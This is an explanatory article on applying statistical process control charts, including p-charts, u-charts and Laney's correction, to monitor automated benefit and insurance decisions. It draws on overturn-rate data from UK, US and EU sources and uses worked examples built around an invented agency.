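# Statistical process control for monitoring automated administrative decisions

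## Process control and automated official decisions

Statistical process control is a set of methods for judging whether a repeated process has changed or is only showing its usual variation. Engineers developed it in factories in the 1920s, and hospitals adopted it later. Government agencies now run similar processes. Software at a tax or benefits office may raise debts, impose sanctions, suspend payments or refuse claims thousands of times a week under one set of rules. A decision stream is a continuing sequence of decisions of one kind, and an adverse decision is one that takes something from a person or refuses them something. To monitor a decision stream, an analyst plots the rate of adverse decisions, or the rate at which people get them reversed, and decides in advance how far that rate may move before someone must investigate or switch the system off.

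### Common and special causes

The central distinction in statistical process control is between common-cause and special-cause variation. It comes from Walter Shewhart, who worked on telephone equipment at Bell Labs and introduced the control chart in a one-page memo in May 1924. Bell's engineers had noticed that readjusting a manufacturing process after every defect made the variation worse. Common-cause variation comes from the many small influences present when a process runs normally, none of them worth investigating. Special-cause variation comes from an identifiable change that a person can find.

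A hypothetical agency suspends about 200 benefit payments a week. The total is 185 one week and 215 another because renewals bunch up and post arrives late. This variation is routine, so a manager would learn nothing useful by demanding an explanation for the 215. Then a data feed from another department fails, the software treats missing records as undeclared changes, and the total rises to 320, an increase with a specific cause that can be dated. A control chart plots the weekly totals in order around a centre line, with control limits usually three standard deviations to either side. If chance in counting were the only source of variation, this agency's limits would be about 158 and 242.

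Statisticians say that a process with only common-cause variation is "in control", a phrase that misleads people because it means only that the process is steady. A factory can produce a steady 4 per cent of scrap, and an agency can wrongly suspend a steady 60 families a week, without any signal on its control chart. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was unlawful from its start, is the standard example used to warn against treating a steady process as a sound one.

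### Two phases

Analysts use a control chart in two phases. In Phase I, the analyst checks whether the process was stable over a period of past data, excludes any weeks with a known special cause, and estimates the baseline rate and its usual spread. In Phase II, the analyst keeps the control limits fixed and compares each new figure with them as it arrives.

In the 2006 review *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall reports that industry has benefited from keeping Phase I and Phase II separate and that health-care users often blur them. Blurring them would also cause problems for a benefits agency. If it recalculates its limits every month from all the data so far, a slow rise in suspensions also raises the centre line. And if a fault was already present during Phase I, it becomes part of the baseline.

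### False alarms against delay

Whatever practical limits are chosen, a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, which is a signal when the process has not changed. Woodall makes this point against analysts who borrow error probabilities from one-off hypothesis tests, because under repeated testing the chance of eventually rejecting a true hypothesis is one. A lasting change will also eventually produce a signal. The usual measure of how long a signal takes is the average run length, the average number of plotted points until the chart signals, which should be long when the process has not changed and short after a real change.

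An ordinary control chart signals when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the points are independent and normally distributed, about 0.27 per cent of them fall outside those limits by chance. When each point has a probability *p* of giving a false signal, false signals are 1/*p* points apart on average, which here is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. That is roughly one false alarm every seven years with weekly figures, or one a year with daily figures.

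The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. With weekly plotting, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 1 − 0.9973^52, or 13 per cent, and half of all such charts will have given one within five years. The 0.27 per cent figure assumes a normal distribution. For a skewed distribution with a single peak, the share of points beyond three standard deviations can be higher, up to 4.9 per cent. Shewhart knew that real data seldom follow the normal curve, and he defended his limits by arguing that they worked in practice.

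Narrower limits shorten both waits at once. Under the same assumptions, the average number of points before a signal is:

| Control limits | No change | Rise of 1 standard deviation | Rise of 2 | Rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 standard deviations | 22 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

At the invented agency, one standard deviation (sigma) is about 14 suspensions a week. With three-sigma limits, a fault that adds 42 suspensions a week produces about 85 extra suspensions before the chart signals. A fault that adds only 14 a week affects more people, producing about 620 extra suspensions, because the chart takes 44 weeks to signal. Woodall describes a companion measure that shows this effect, the average number of observations to signal, where each observation in a decision stream is one person's case.

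### How an automated rule resembles a factory

Statistical process control suits an automated rule better than an office of caseworkers. Thousands of decisions a week give fairly steady rates, and the software can record every decision, so the analyst doesn't need to sample. A caseworker who misreads a provision affects only their own cases, which are diluted in the office's totals, but if a programmer miscodes the provision, every claimant in the same circumstances gets the same wrong answer from the day of release. If that group is large enough, the total jumps on a date that the agency can check against its record of software changes.

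The comparison with a factory is limited because a factory chooses its raw material, while an agency takes whoever applies. If a benefits agency received many more claims from self-employed people, whose incomes are harder to verify, it might refuse more claims without any change in its rule. Hospitals have the same difficulty. Woodall notes that nobody can reasonably assume the same chance of survival for heart-surgery patients of very different ages and conditions, so analysts first estimate each patient's risk with a statistical model and chart the results against that estimate.

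A change in the law can also cause a signal. If a lower income limit takes effect in April, refusals rise that month and the chart signals a change that the legislature ordered. The signal is correct but isn't evidence of a fault, and someone still has to investigate to find the cause.

An agency can switch off an automated decision rule the same afternoon it finds a problem. This makes stopping easier than in some health monitoring, since Woodall observes that nobody can adjust the process in public-health surveillance to bring it quickly back to normal. Stopping is still harder than in a manufacturing plant, because the agency cannot scrap bad decisions like defective products when a family may already have missed its rent as a result.

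The hardest difference is that the accuracy of a decision is harder to measure than the dimensions of a manufactured part. An inspector can measure a bolt with a gauge, but to check whether a refusal was right, someone has to reopen the file, and even then two competent reviewers may disagree. Charts of automated decisions therefore usually track a proxy for quality, such as the suspension rate or the overturn rate (the share of challenged decisions that are reversed). These rates can change when accuracy has not, and can also stay the same when it falls.

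### Quality control in adjudication since 1973

American benefit programmes faced the problem of measuring decision quality long before automation. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to start reporting statistics at once on the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of claims decisions, in its recommendation *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. The figures were to be broken down by type of case, stage of the process, and management unit or, where appropriate, individual adjudicator. That design suits a human workforce, because a manager can find an office whose decisions have drifted and retrain its staff.

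*Veterans' Benefits*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes problems in a "statistical quality control system" for veterans' claims that the veterans' agency was still working to fix. The agency now required its regional offices to review randomly selected cases, but a study of whether it could measure the extent of erroneous payments was still being planned.

In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw described inconsistent decisions in Social Security hearings. Award rates varied widely from judge to judge, and federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials appealed to them. Quality reviewers noted only relatively clear errors, and they looked at awards too late to correct them. Mashaw wrote that a neutral observer might see a system "wildly out of control". Yet the system could have been in control in Shewhart's sense. If the judges differ by the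 same wide margin every year, the yearly award rate is flat, and a chart of that rate doesn't show the differences between judges.

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) returns to the subject, citing a report prepared for the Conference by Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray. Much of it concerns which files to reopen. Random sampling can take up reviewers' time with cases unlikely to present problems, while targeted selection helps with known problems but may miss others. ACUS also warns agencies against judging quality from appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be representative, and the same caution applies to any chart of overturn rates. It suggests that agencies with large caseloads use data analytics and AI tools to find anomalies and systemic trends. This is close to process control, but neither recommendation mentions control charts.

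Published examples of agencies using control charts to monitor their automated decisions are very hard to find. The American documents instead describe reviewers reopening a number of files and reporting on their quality. Hospitals chart infection rates, patient falls and waiting times, and Britain's National Health Service recommends the method, so most of the evidence on how control charts perform when the subjects are people comes from health care. The evidence for welfare systems is weaker because it consists largely of reconstructions, in which analysts take a known failure and work out when a chart would have shown it.

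### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires both the supplier of a high-risk system (the "provider") and the body that uses it (the "deployer") to monitor how it performs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to consider that its use may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime under a written plan, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for that plan.

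Neither article contains a numerical trigger. An agency could treat a signal on a control chart as its "reason to consider" that a risk exists, but it would have to choose the control limits itself. It would also need data to estimate a baseline. Article 26 requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, and an agency that kept them only that long would have about 26 weekly points.

These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems relevant here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the timetable, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities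 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the federal rules in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" where its output is a principal basis for decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, on benefit fraud or on penalties. Agencies must monitor such uses so that they can detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its context or data. This closely resembles Phase II monitoring, except that the monitoring section sets no control limits or any other rate or level at which an agency must act.

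The memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet those practices unless a senior official grants a waiver. This requirement depends on compliance with the practices, so a tripling of the refusal rate would not by itself trigger it. OMB also excludes from its definition of AI any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so the memorandum would not cover a fixed debt formula like Robodebt's.

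Australian guidance covers more kinds of system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a March update of a 2007 guide, applies to both traditional rules-based systems and machine learning. It advises agencies to monitor and review their systems in an ongoing cycle, and to be able to determine the scale of any errors and correct them. Its summary checklist gives no figures for either task. The guide is advisory, and the Australian Government Architecture, a federal site for digital policy, "encourages" agencies to apply it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), written for officials who commission legislation, goes further and calls it good practice for a law that permits automated decisions to require publication of the quality assurance arrangements. An agency under such a law could publish its control limits, and the action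 it will take after a signal, before the system makes its first decision.

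## Choosing what to count

A fault in an automated system shows up in an agency's records in stages. Suppose the data feed at the invented agency fails on a Monday. The software suspends more payments that night, so the count of suspensions rises before anyone outside the agency knows. Later that week, people receive letters and telephone the agency. Over the following weeks, some of them ask for a review, reviewers later reverse some of the suspensions, and refunds come last. An analyst can chart any of these, but the early measures are weak evidence that the decisions were wrong, and by the time the later, more accurate measures are available, the fault may have run for months.

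| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Typical delay | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of adverse decisions | Adverse decisions that week | None | Same day or week | Caseload growth; a backlog cleared in one batch |
| Adverse decisions per case processed | Adverse decisions that week | All cases decided that week | Same week | A change in which cases enter the stream |
| Calls and complaints | Attempted calls and complaints about the decision | Adverse decisions in the past fortnight | Days to weeks | Full phone lines; press coverage |
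| Requests for review | Requests received | Adverse decisions from the same period | Weeks | Deadlines; access to advice; publicity |
| Overturn rate | Challenged decisions reversed | Challenges decided | One month to a year | Who appeals; how reviewers work |
| Money refunded | Sums repaid after reversals | Sums withheld by decisions from the same period | Months or longer | A few very large repayments |

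Published figures give a rough idea of the delays. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a disability benefit that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs in England and Wales. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports a median of 43 days for internal reviews of new claims in April 2026. Tribunals hear the appeals that follow, and the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that social security cases that ended between April and June 2026 took 37 weeks on average.

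Even the count of adverse decisions can lag behind its cause. UK jobcentres began bringing back face-to-face appointments in April 2021, but DWP did not record a rise in the rate of benefit sanctions (payment cuts for breaking a condition of the benefit) until June, because people first had to miss a requirement. Calls can arrive sooner than any review. HMRC, the UK tax authority, had both call and outcome data for its Child Benefit suspensions of 2025.

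### Counts and denominators

A raw count grows with the caseload. *Benefit Sanctions Statistics* (Webster, 2026) reports 629,249 sanctions under Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, in the year to October 2025, up from 230,720 in the year to January 2020, when Universal Credit was still replacing older benefits. The monthly average reached 58,003 in the latest quarter, the highest since the measure began. But the share of claimants sanctioned each month had stayed near 2.5 per cent since early 2022 and had only just risen to 2.85 per cent. About 2.04 million people were liable to sanctions, so a rate of 2.5 per cent would have produced about 51,000 sanctions a month. The higher rate therefore accounts for roughly 7,000 of the 58,000. An analyst looking for a fault should ask about those 7,000, though all 58,000 matter for measuring hardship.

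The monthly sanction rate in that quarter was the highest since the pandemic, but another measure, the share of claimants serving a sanction at a given moment, was 5.86 per cent, below the 6.22 per cent of the last full quarter under the previous government. This second figure depends on how long sanctions last as well as how many staff impose, and Webster finds that a growing proportion last four weeks or less. New decisions are the better numerator for detecting a fault, because a rise in them is visible even when sanctions are getting shorter.

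The numerator and denominator should also cover the same people. DWP's *Benefit Sanctions statistics to May 2025* counts the claimants liable to sanctions on the second Thursday of each month. Someone who receives a sanction and then moves into an exempt group before that Thursday appears in the numerator but not the denominator. The effect is probably small in a normal month but would be larger in a month when the department moved many people between groups.

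A rate can also change because its denominator has. In Medicare Advantage, the part of US public health insurance that private insurers run, doctors must often get the insurer's approval, or "prior authorization", before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the insurers UnitedHealth and Elevance denied 12.8 and 4.2 per cent of requests respectively. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Elevance 3.0, which works out at 12.8 and 12.6 denials per 100 members. Elevance's denial rate is a third of UnitedHealth's largely because Elevance requires approval for many more services and grants it for most of them.

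The same thing can happen over time within one insurer. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, a practice called "gold carding". KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) warns that this can lower the reported approval rate. Suppose an insurer denies 60 of 1,000 requests, or 6 per cent. It then exempts doctors who had sent 500 of those requests and received 10 of the denials. It now denies 50 of the remaining 500, so its denial rate rises to 10 per cent even though it denies fewer requests.

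Comparing award rates with different denominators helps narrow down why the PIP award rate changed. DWP automatically refuses people who don't return a form by the deadline, and it sometimes alters that deadline, which changes the award rate. It therefore also publishes a rate for completed assessments only. Between the quarters ending April 2025 and April 2026, the award rate fell from 43 to 37 per cent for new claims and from 50 to 44 per cent for completed assessments. Since both fell by six percentage points, missed form deadlines are unlikely to be the main explanation.

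A fault can change the denominator too. If software wrongly closes incomplete applications as "withdrawn" and the agency leaves withdrawn cases out of its figures, the refusal rate may fall as more people lose out. The simplest protection is to plot the numerator, the denominator and the rate separately, and to keep one denominator that the software can't alter, such as the number of applications received.

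### What the overturn rate measures

People challenge only a minority of decisions, and they often win. The next table draws on data from DWP, KFF and the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The inspector general's report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay.

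| Decisions | Share challenged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PIP, initial decisions 2021–25: internal review | 20% | 16% |
| PIP, initial decisions 2021–25: tribunal | 7% | 65% of those heard |
| PIP, reviews of existing awards 2021–25: internal review | 12% | 28% |
| PIP, reviews of existing awards 2021–25: tribunal | 4% | 80% of those heard |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
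| Skilled nursing facility denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

The PIP shares are of all decisions, including awards, because people also challenge awards they think are too low.

The share of Medicare Advantage denials overturned on appeal is far higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 authorisation denials from one week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians checked the files and found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of the denials that people appealed in 2014–16. The gap is far too wide for the different years to explain. Wrong denials that the insurer reversed within three months made up only 3 per cent of all denials,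 so most of the wrong ones were still in force after three months.

Selection into appeal accounts for the gap. Let *e* be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly refused person appeals, and *b* the chance that a rightly refused person does. If the tribunal always reaches the correct answer, the overturn rate is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

The overturn rate equals the error rate only if wrongly and rightly refused people are equally likely to appeal. Suppose 27 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal and 2 per cent of rightly refused people do. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the overturn rate is 60 per cent. The next table shows what may happen when the error rate doubles to 20 per cent, with 10,000 refusals in each case.

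| | Before the fault | Same appeal habits | Publicity brings in weaker appeals | New errors hit people who never appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 270 | 540 | 540 | 270 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 180 | 160 | 360 | 160 |
| All appeals | 450 | 700 | 900 | 430 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 77% | 60% | 63% |
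| Overturned, as a share of all refusals | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

When errors double and appeal habits stay the same, the overturn rate rises by less than a third. When press coverage prompts more people who were rightly refused to appeal, the overturn rate doesn't change, but the number of appeals doubles. The last column is the most worrying, because a fault that affects people without advice or the energy to appeal hardly changes any measure based on appeals. Only the earlier measures, or an independent check of the files, could detect it.

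British tribunal figures show a similar pattern. Social security appeals rose 55 per cent, from 30,000 in April to June 2025 to 46,000 a year later, while the overturn rate at hearings was 60 per cent in both quarters. Many of the extra appeals may have come from a shrinking review backlog, because claimants must finish an internal review before they can appeal, and DWP cleared 42 per cent more PIP reviews in the quarter ending April 2026 than a year before. The flat overturn rate doesn't show whether more errors or faster reviews caused the increase. Medicare Advantage figures are ambiguous in the same way. Denials rose from about 3.2 million in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024, while the overturn rate went from 81.7 per cent (KFF's figure for 2023) to 80.7 per cent.

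The overturn rate can also change when the original decisions haven't. In 2019 DWP began to contact PIP claimants during internal reviews to collect more evidence, and the share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. DWP also concedes some appeals before the hearing, which removes them from the tribunal's figures. It conceded 37 per cent of PIP appeals against initial decisions made in 2020–21 and 17 per cent of those against decisions made in 2024–25. The mix of cases affects the rate too, since tribunals overturn 67 per cent of PIP decisions at hearings but 45 per cent of Universal Credit decisions. And a reversal may mean only that the claimant supplied a missing document, which KFF suggests as one possible explanation for the high American rates.

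People's willingness to challenge decisions differs between institutions. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) seeks to explain why people ask for reconsideration of PIP decisions more often than of decisions on Adult Disability Payment, which replaced PIP in Scotland. Among American insurers, the share of denials appealed ranges from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Nobody outside DWP can make the comparison for Universal Credit sanctions because, as Webster points out, DWP has never published appeal data for the full service. He cites a study of advice agencies' case files in which tribunals upheld only 5 of 36 sanctions, but the study covered only claimants who had found an adviser.

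To measure the error rate itself, an agency has to reopen a random sample of files, including those nobody challenged. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, describes how the US Department of Labor does this for unemployment insurance. Each year it checks at least 150 denials of each of three types in every state, using new interviews as well as the existing file. Over ten years it found that between 9 and 19 per cent of denials were improper. Here too, the agency has to define an error carefully. California had errors in 97 per cent of its denials for insufficient earnings, but only 26 per cent of those denials were improper.

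Sampling on this scale yields too few cases for a weekly chart. A sample of 150 takes a year to collect, and with an 11 per cent error rate its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. It is best used to check occasionally whether the faster measures still track accuracy.

### Comparing decisions at the same age

Most published overturn rates group cases by the date the appeal ended. The average case takes 37 weeks, so a fault in January affects the tribunal's figures mainly in the autumn, when the appeals it caused are mixed with appeals against decisions made before and after it. To connect outcomes with a fault, the analyst has to group cases by the date of the original decision.

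Grouping by decision date creates a different problem, because recent decisions have had less time to be overturned. DWP groups its PIP outcomes this way and warns that the figures for later periods could still rise. For Employment and Support Allowance, an older sickness benefit, DWP's *ESA outcomes of Work Capability Assessments including mandatory reconsiderations and appeals* (2026) gives initial outcomes up to December 2025 but appeal outcomes only for claims that began by March 2025. Waiting makes the figures more complete, but they then arrive far too late to stop a faulty system.

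A faster remedy is to compare groups at an equal age. These invented figures show the share of all suspensions that reviewers have overturned, as an analyst would see them on 31 July:

| Month of suspension | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 120 days | To date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| March | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| May | 0.9% | 2.3% | Not yet known | 2.5% |

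May looks better than January in the final column, but its share of suspensions reversed within 60 days is double January's. The 30-day column would have shown the difference by the end of June. A shorter window gives an earlier warning but counts fewer reversals, so an agency might chart both. The denominator is every suspension made that month, whether or not anyone challenged it. This avoids one weakness of the usual overturn rate, which stays flat in the publicity example above while the share reversed doubles.

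Equal-age figures still depend on how fast reviewers work. The median PIP review of a new claim took 43 days, down from 79 a quarter earlier, so the share of reviews finished within 60 days of the request rose from under half to over half. The share of decisions overturned within 60 days would therefore rise even if accuracy were unchanged. The analyst can guard against this by also charting the share of decisions that people challenge within 30 days, because a backlog in the review office doesn't affect when requests arrive.

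An agency can do any of this only if its records link each decision to its later outcome. In 2026 someone asked Social Security Scotland how many applications for Adult Disability Payment it had refused and then awarded after a challenge. According to the Scottish Government's *Social Security Scotland* (2026), the agency replied that staff would have to check every case by hand, which would cost more than the £600 limit for information requests. An agency without these links can count its refusals and reversals but can't draw up the table above.

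### Splitting a stream

An overall rate can hide a serious problem in one group of cases. In the inspector general's study of nursing facilities, insurers denied 12 per cent of requests overall, but they denied 40 per cent of those for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 per cent of those for everyone else. These figures imply that residents made only about 3 per cent of the requests. If their denial rate had doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall rate would have risen by well under one percentage point. Rates also differed by who made the decision, at 14 per cent for the contractor naviHealth and 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves.

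Overturn rates also need to be split by facility type. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same insurers, in the same month, overturned 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 95 per cent for skilled nursing facilities.

The useful ways to split the counts correspond to the ways a system can fail. Splitting by rule can reveal a miscoded provision. Splitting by software release separates decisions made before and after an update, and if the agency introduces the update gradually, it can compare the old and new versions in the same week. Splitting by region helps when local offices supply the data. Splitting by claimant group helps when the software handles some people's records differently, such as those with irregular earnings or a recent change of address.

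In unemployment insurance, the rate of improper denials differs widely by procedure. Nationally, 11 per cent of denials for insufficient earnings were improper in 2023. The rate was 6 per cent where the state had not recalculated the worker's earnings, but 56 per cent where it had recalculated them without applying the alternative periods that the law in many states allows. O'Rourke cautions that recalculated cases may be harder to begin with, so reviewers can use the difference to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that the procedure is at fault.

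A separate chart for each group contains fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on its refusal rate. If a proportion *p* of *n* cases ends in refusal, the standard deviation of the refusal rate from chance alone is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a 10 per cent refusal rate, that is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 cases a week and 3 points for 100 cases. The upper three-sigma limit is therefore about 10.9 per cent for the whole stream and 19 per cent for a group of 100. If a fault doubles refusals in that group from 10 a week to 20, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,010, a third of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. A separate chart for the group has slightly better than an even chance of signalling each week.

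With much smaller groups, the figures become close to useless. The American national figure of 56 per cent is based on 582 sampled cases, but the matching figure for California, 90 per cent, is based on 27, and one of Georgia's percentages is based on two. An analyst can combine several weeks of cases to get a larger sample, but will then detect changes later.

Splits also depend on stable labels. Webster found that the share of Universal Credit sanctions recorded as being for missed interviews jumped from 72.7 per cent in September 2018 to 94.8 per cent in November. He suspects that staff switched to the reason that was easiest to support with evidence when new checks added to their work, though DWP hasn't said when those checks began. A chart for each recorded reason would have signalled that autumn even if the sanctions hadn't changed. Codes assigned by software are less likely to shift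 in this way than codes chosen by staff, but a new release can redefine them. It is therefore safer to fix a short list of splits in advance, each tied to a plausible fault, especially as every extra chart adds false alarms.

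## Control charts for rates and counts

The choice of chart depends on whether one case can contribute more than one event. A sanction decision either goes against the claimant or doesn't, so a p-chart (p for proportion) is used to plot the share of decisions that do. A suspended claimant may phone more than once, so a u-chart (u for unit) is used to plot calls per suspension. Both charts use three-sigma limits, but the formula for the standard deviation differs.

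### Shares of decisions: the p-chart

Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, build a p-chart from 24 quarters of deaths among hospital patients with broken hips. They get the centre line by dividing all the deaths, 345, by all the patients, 1,406, which gives 25 per cent. Averaging the 24 quarterly rates instead would give a quiet quarter as much weight as a busy one. If *p̄* is the centre line and *nᵢ* the number of cases in period *i*, the limits for that period are

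*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*nᵢ*).

The first quarter had 56 patients, so its limits are about 7 and 42 per cent. With so few patients, only a very large change in the rate would produce a signal, and none of the 24 quarters produced one.

Suppose an agency's automated system makes 4,000 decisions a week and 5 per cent of them end in a sanction. The standard deviation of the weekly sanction rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/4,000), or 0.345 percentage points. Control limits three standard deviations from the centre line are then 3.97 and 6.03 per cent, so the chart signals in any week with 242 or more sanctions, or 158 or fewer. In a holiday week with only 2,500 decisions, the centre line stays at 5 per cent but the limits widen to 3.69 and 6.31 per cent.

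The formula assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, that the underlying probability is constant, and that outcomes are independent. Mohammed and colleagues say that no health-care process can meet all these conditions exactly, but that the chart is still useful in practice. Benefits software doesn't meet them all either. A partial award is a third outcome, which the analyst has to count as either a success or a refusal. If the software suspends everyone whose record is missing from one data file, hundreds of outcomes depend on a single event.

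Points can also lie suspiciously close to the centre line. Mohammed and colleagues retell a case from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which an inspector was too frightened to record the true failure rates and made up figures just inside the target. An agency that charts the results of its own file reviews should check that they were recorded accurately if the points vary very little.

Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each point should include enough cases to expect at least five of each outcome. At a 5 per cent refusal rate, that means 100 cases. A lower control limit above zero requires 172 cases at the same rate, and is useful because some faults make the refusal rate fall. Benneyan also suggests collecting at least 25 to 35 points before concluding that a process is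 stable. Six months of weekly figures barely meet that minimum, and quarterly figures would take six to nine years.

### Events per case: the u-chart

For the u-chart, the analyst divides all the events in the baseline by all the cases to get the average rate *ū*. The limits are

*ū* ± 3√(*ū*/*nᵢ*).

This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur one at a time, with no fixed maximum. If an agency usually receives 300 calls about 200 suspensions, *ū* is 1.5 calls per suspension and the limits are 1.24 and 1.76. HMRC's figures for calls about its 2025 Child Benefit suspensions are data of this kind.

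However, calls do not arrive independently, because people who can't get an answer ring again. If every caller rang exactly twice, the true standard deviation would be 41 per cent larger than the formula gives, and the chart would give a false signal about once every 30 weeks instead of once every 370. Counting callers instead of calls removes most of the problem, if the telephone system can recognise repeat callers.

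When the number of cases barely changes, a plain count is easier to explain. *Calculating Control Limits*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts, plots the same hospital infections as about 23 a month and as 7.5 per 10,000 patient-days, and suggests that the count may be better for teaching because people understand it more easily. The limits for a count averaging *c̄* are *c̄* ± 3√*c̄*, which gives the limits of 158 and 242 for the invented agency with 200 suspensions a week.

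### What volume does to the limits

Both formulas divide by the number of cases, so the limits narrow as the caseload grows. At 400,000 decisions a week, the limits around a 5 per cent sanction rate are 4.90 and 5.10 per cent. In theory, the chart could detect a change of a fifth of a percentage point almost at once. In practice, the true rate is never steady enough for limits this narrow, because it shifts when bank holidays delay the post, a backlog clears in one batch, or the self-employed file their returns in the same fortnight.

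In the next table, such influences are assumed to make the true rate vary around 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, which nobody at the agency would consider large enough to discuss.

| Decisions a week | Control limits | Signals if the true rate is constant | Signals if it wanders slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.97% and 6.03% | One week in 370 | One week in 168 |
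| 40,000 | 4.67% and 5.33% | One week in 370 | One week in 13 |
| 400,000 | 4.90% and 5.10% | One week in 370 | One week in 2 |

This extra variation, which spreads the points more widely than chance in counting would, is called overdispersion. The underlying rate wanders by the same amount in every row. At 4,000 decisions a week, chance variation mostly hides the wandering, but at 400,000 there is hardly any chance variation left, and the wandering accounts for nearly all the variation on the chart. Differences between claimants don't cause overdispersion by themselves. The formula still holds if the mix of easy and hard cases is the same every week. Overdispersion arises when the average chance of a sanction changes from one week to the next.

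English emergency departments provide a real example at close to this scale. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, from the same textbook, reports 20 weeks of national figures on patients seen within four hours, at about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, 4.7 per cent of patients waited longer than four hours, and the weekly share ranged from 3.8 to 5.4 per cent. The p-chart formula gives limits of about 4.59 and 4.83 per cent, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, so an agency that had to investigate every signal would be doing so in most weeks.

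### Laney's correction

The old remedy was to treat each weekly percentage as a single measurement and set the limits from the week-to-week variation in the percentages. This works if every week has about the same number of cases. If not, the limits are straight lines that don't adjust for the difference between a week of 4,000 decisions and a week of 400. The statistician David Laney published a solution in 2002. His *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* justifies it with a question from another statistician, Donald Wheeler: "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?"

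The corrected chart is called a p′-chart (p-prime). The analyst builds it in four steps:

1. Work out each week's standard deviation *σᵢ* from the ordinary p-chart formula.
2. Standardise each week's rate *pᵢ*, so that *zᵢ* = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)/*σᵢ*. This is the number of standard deviations between that week and the centre.
3. Take the difference between each *z* and the one before it, ignoring the sign. Average these "moving ranges" and divide by 1.128, the average gap between two random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Call the result *σ_z*.
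4. Set the limits at *p̄* ± 3*σᵢσ_z*.

If the data contain only chance variation, *σ_z* is close to one and the limits barely change. For the emergency departments it is 10.6, which moves the limits to about 3.4 and 6.0 per cent, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. A u′-chart uses the same steps with √(*ū*/*nᵢ*) as the standard deviation.

The correction has some technical weaknesses. With a 20-week baseline, *σ_z* can easily be a fifth too high or too low by chance. A few extreme weeks can also inflate it, so some software first discards any moving range more than about 3.27 times the average. The formula also multiplies all the variation by a factor that shrinks as volume grows, although variation in the true rate doesn't depend on volume. If the agency in the last row of the table above made only 100,000 decisions in a week, Laney's limits would be 0.92 percentage points either side of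 the centre, when they should be 0.50. This hardly matters for the emergency departments, whose volume varied by about a tenth, but it would matter for a system that runs a huge batch once a quarter.

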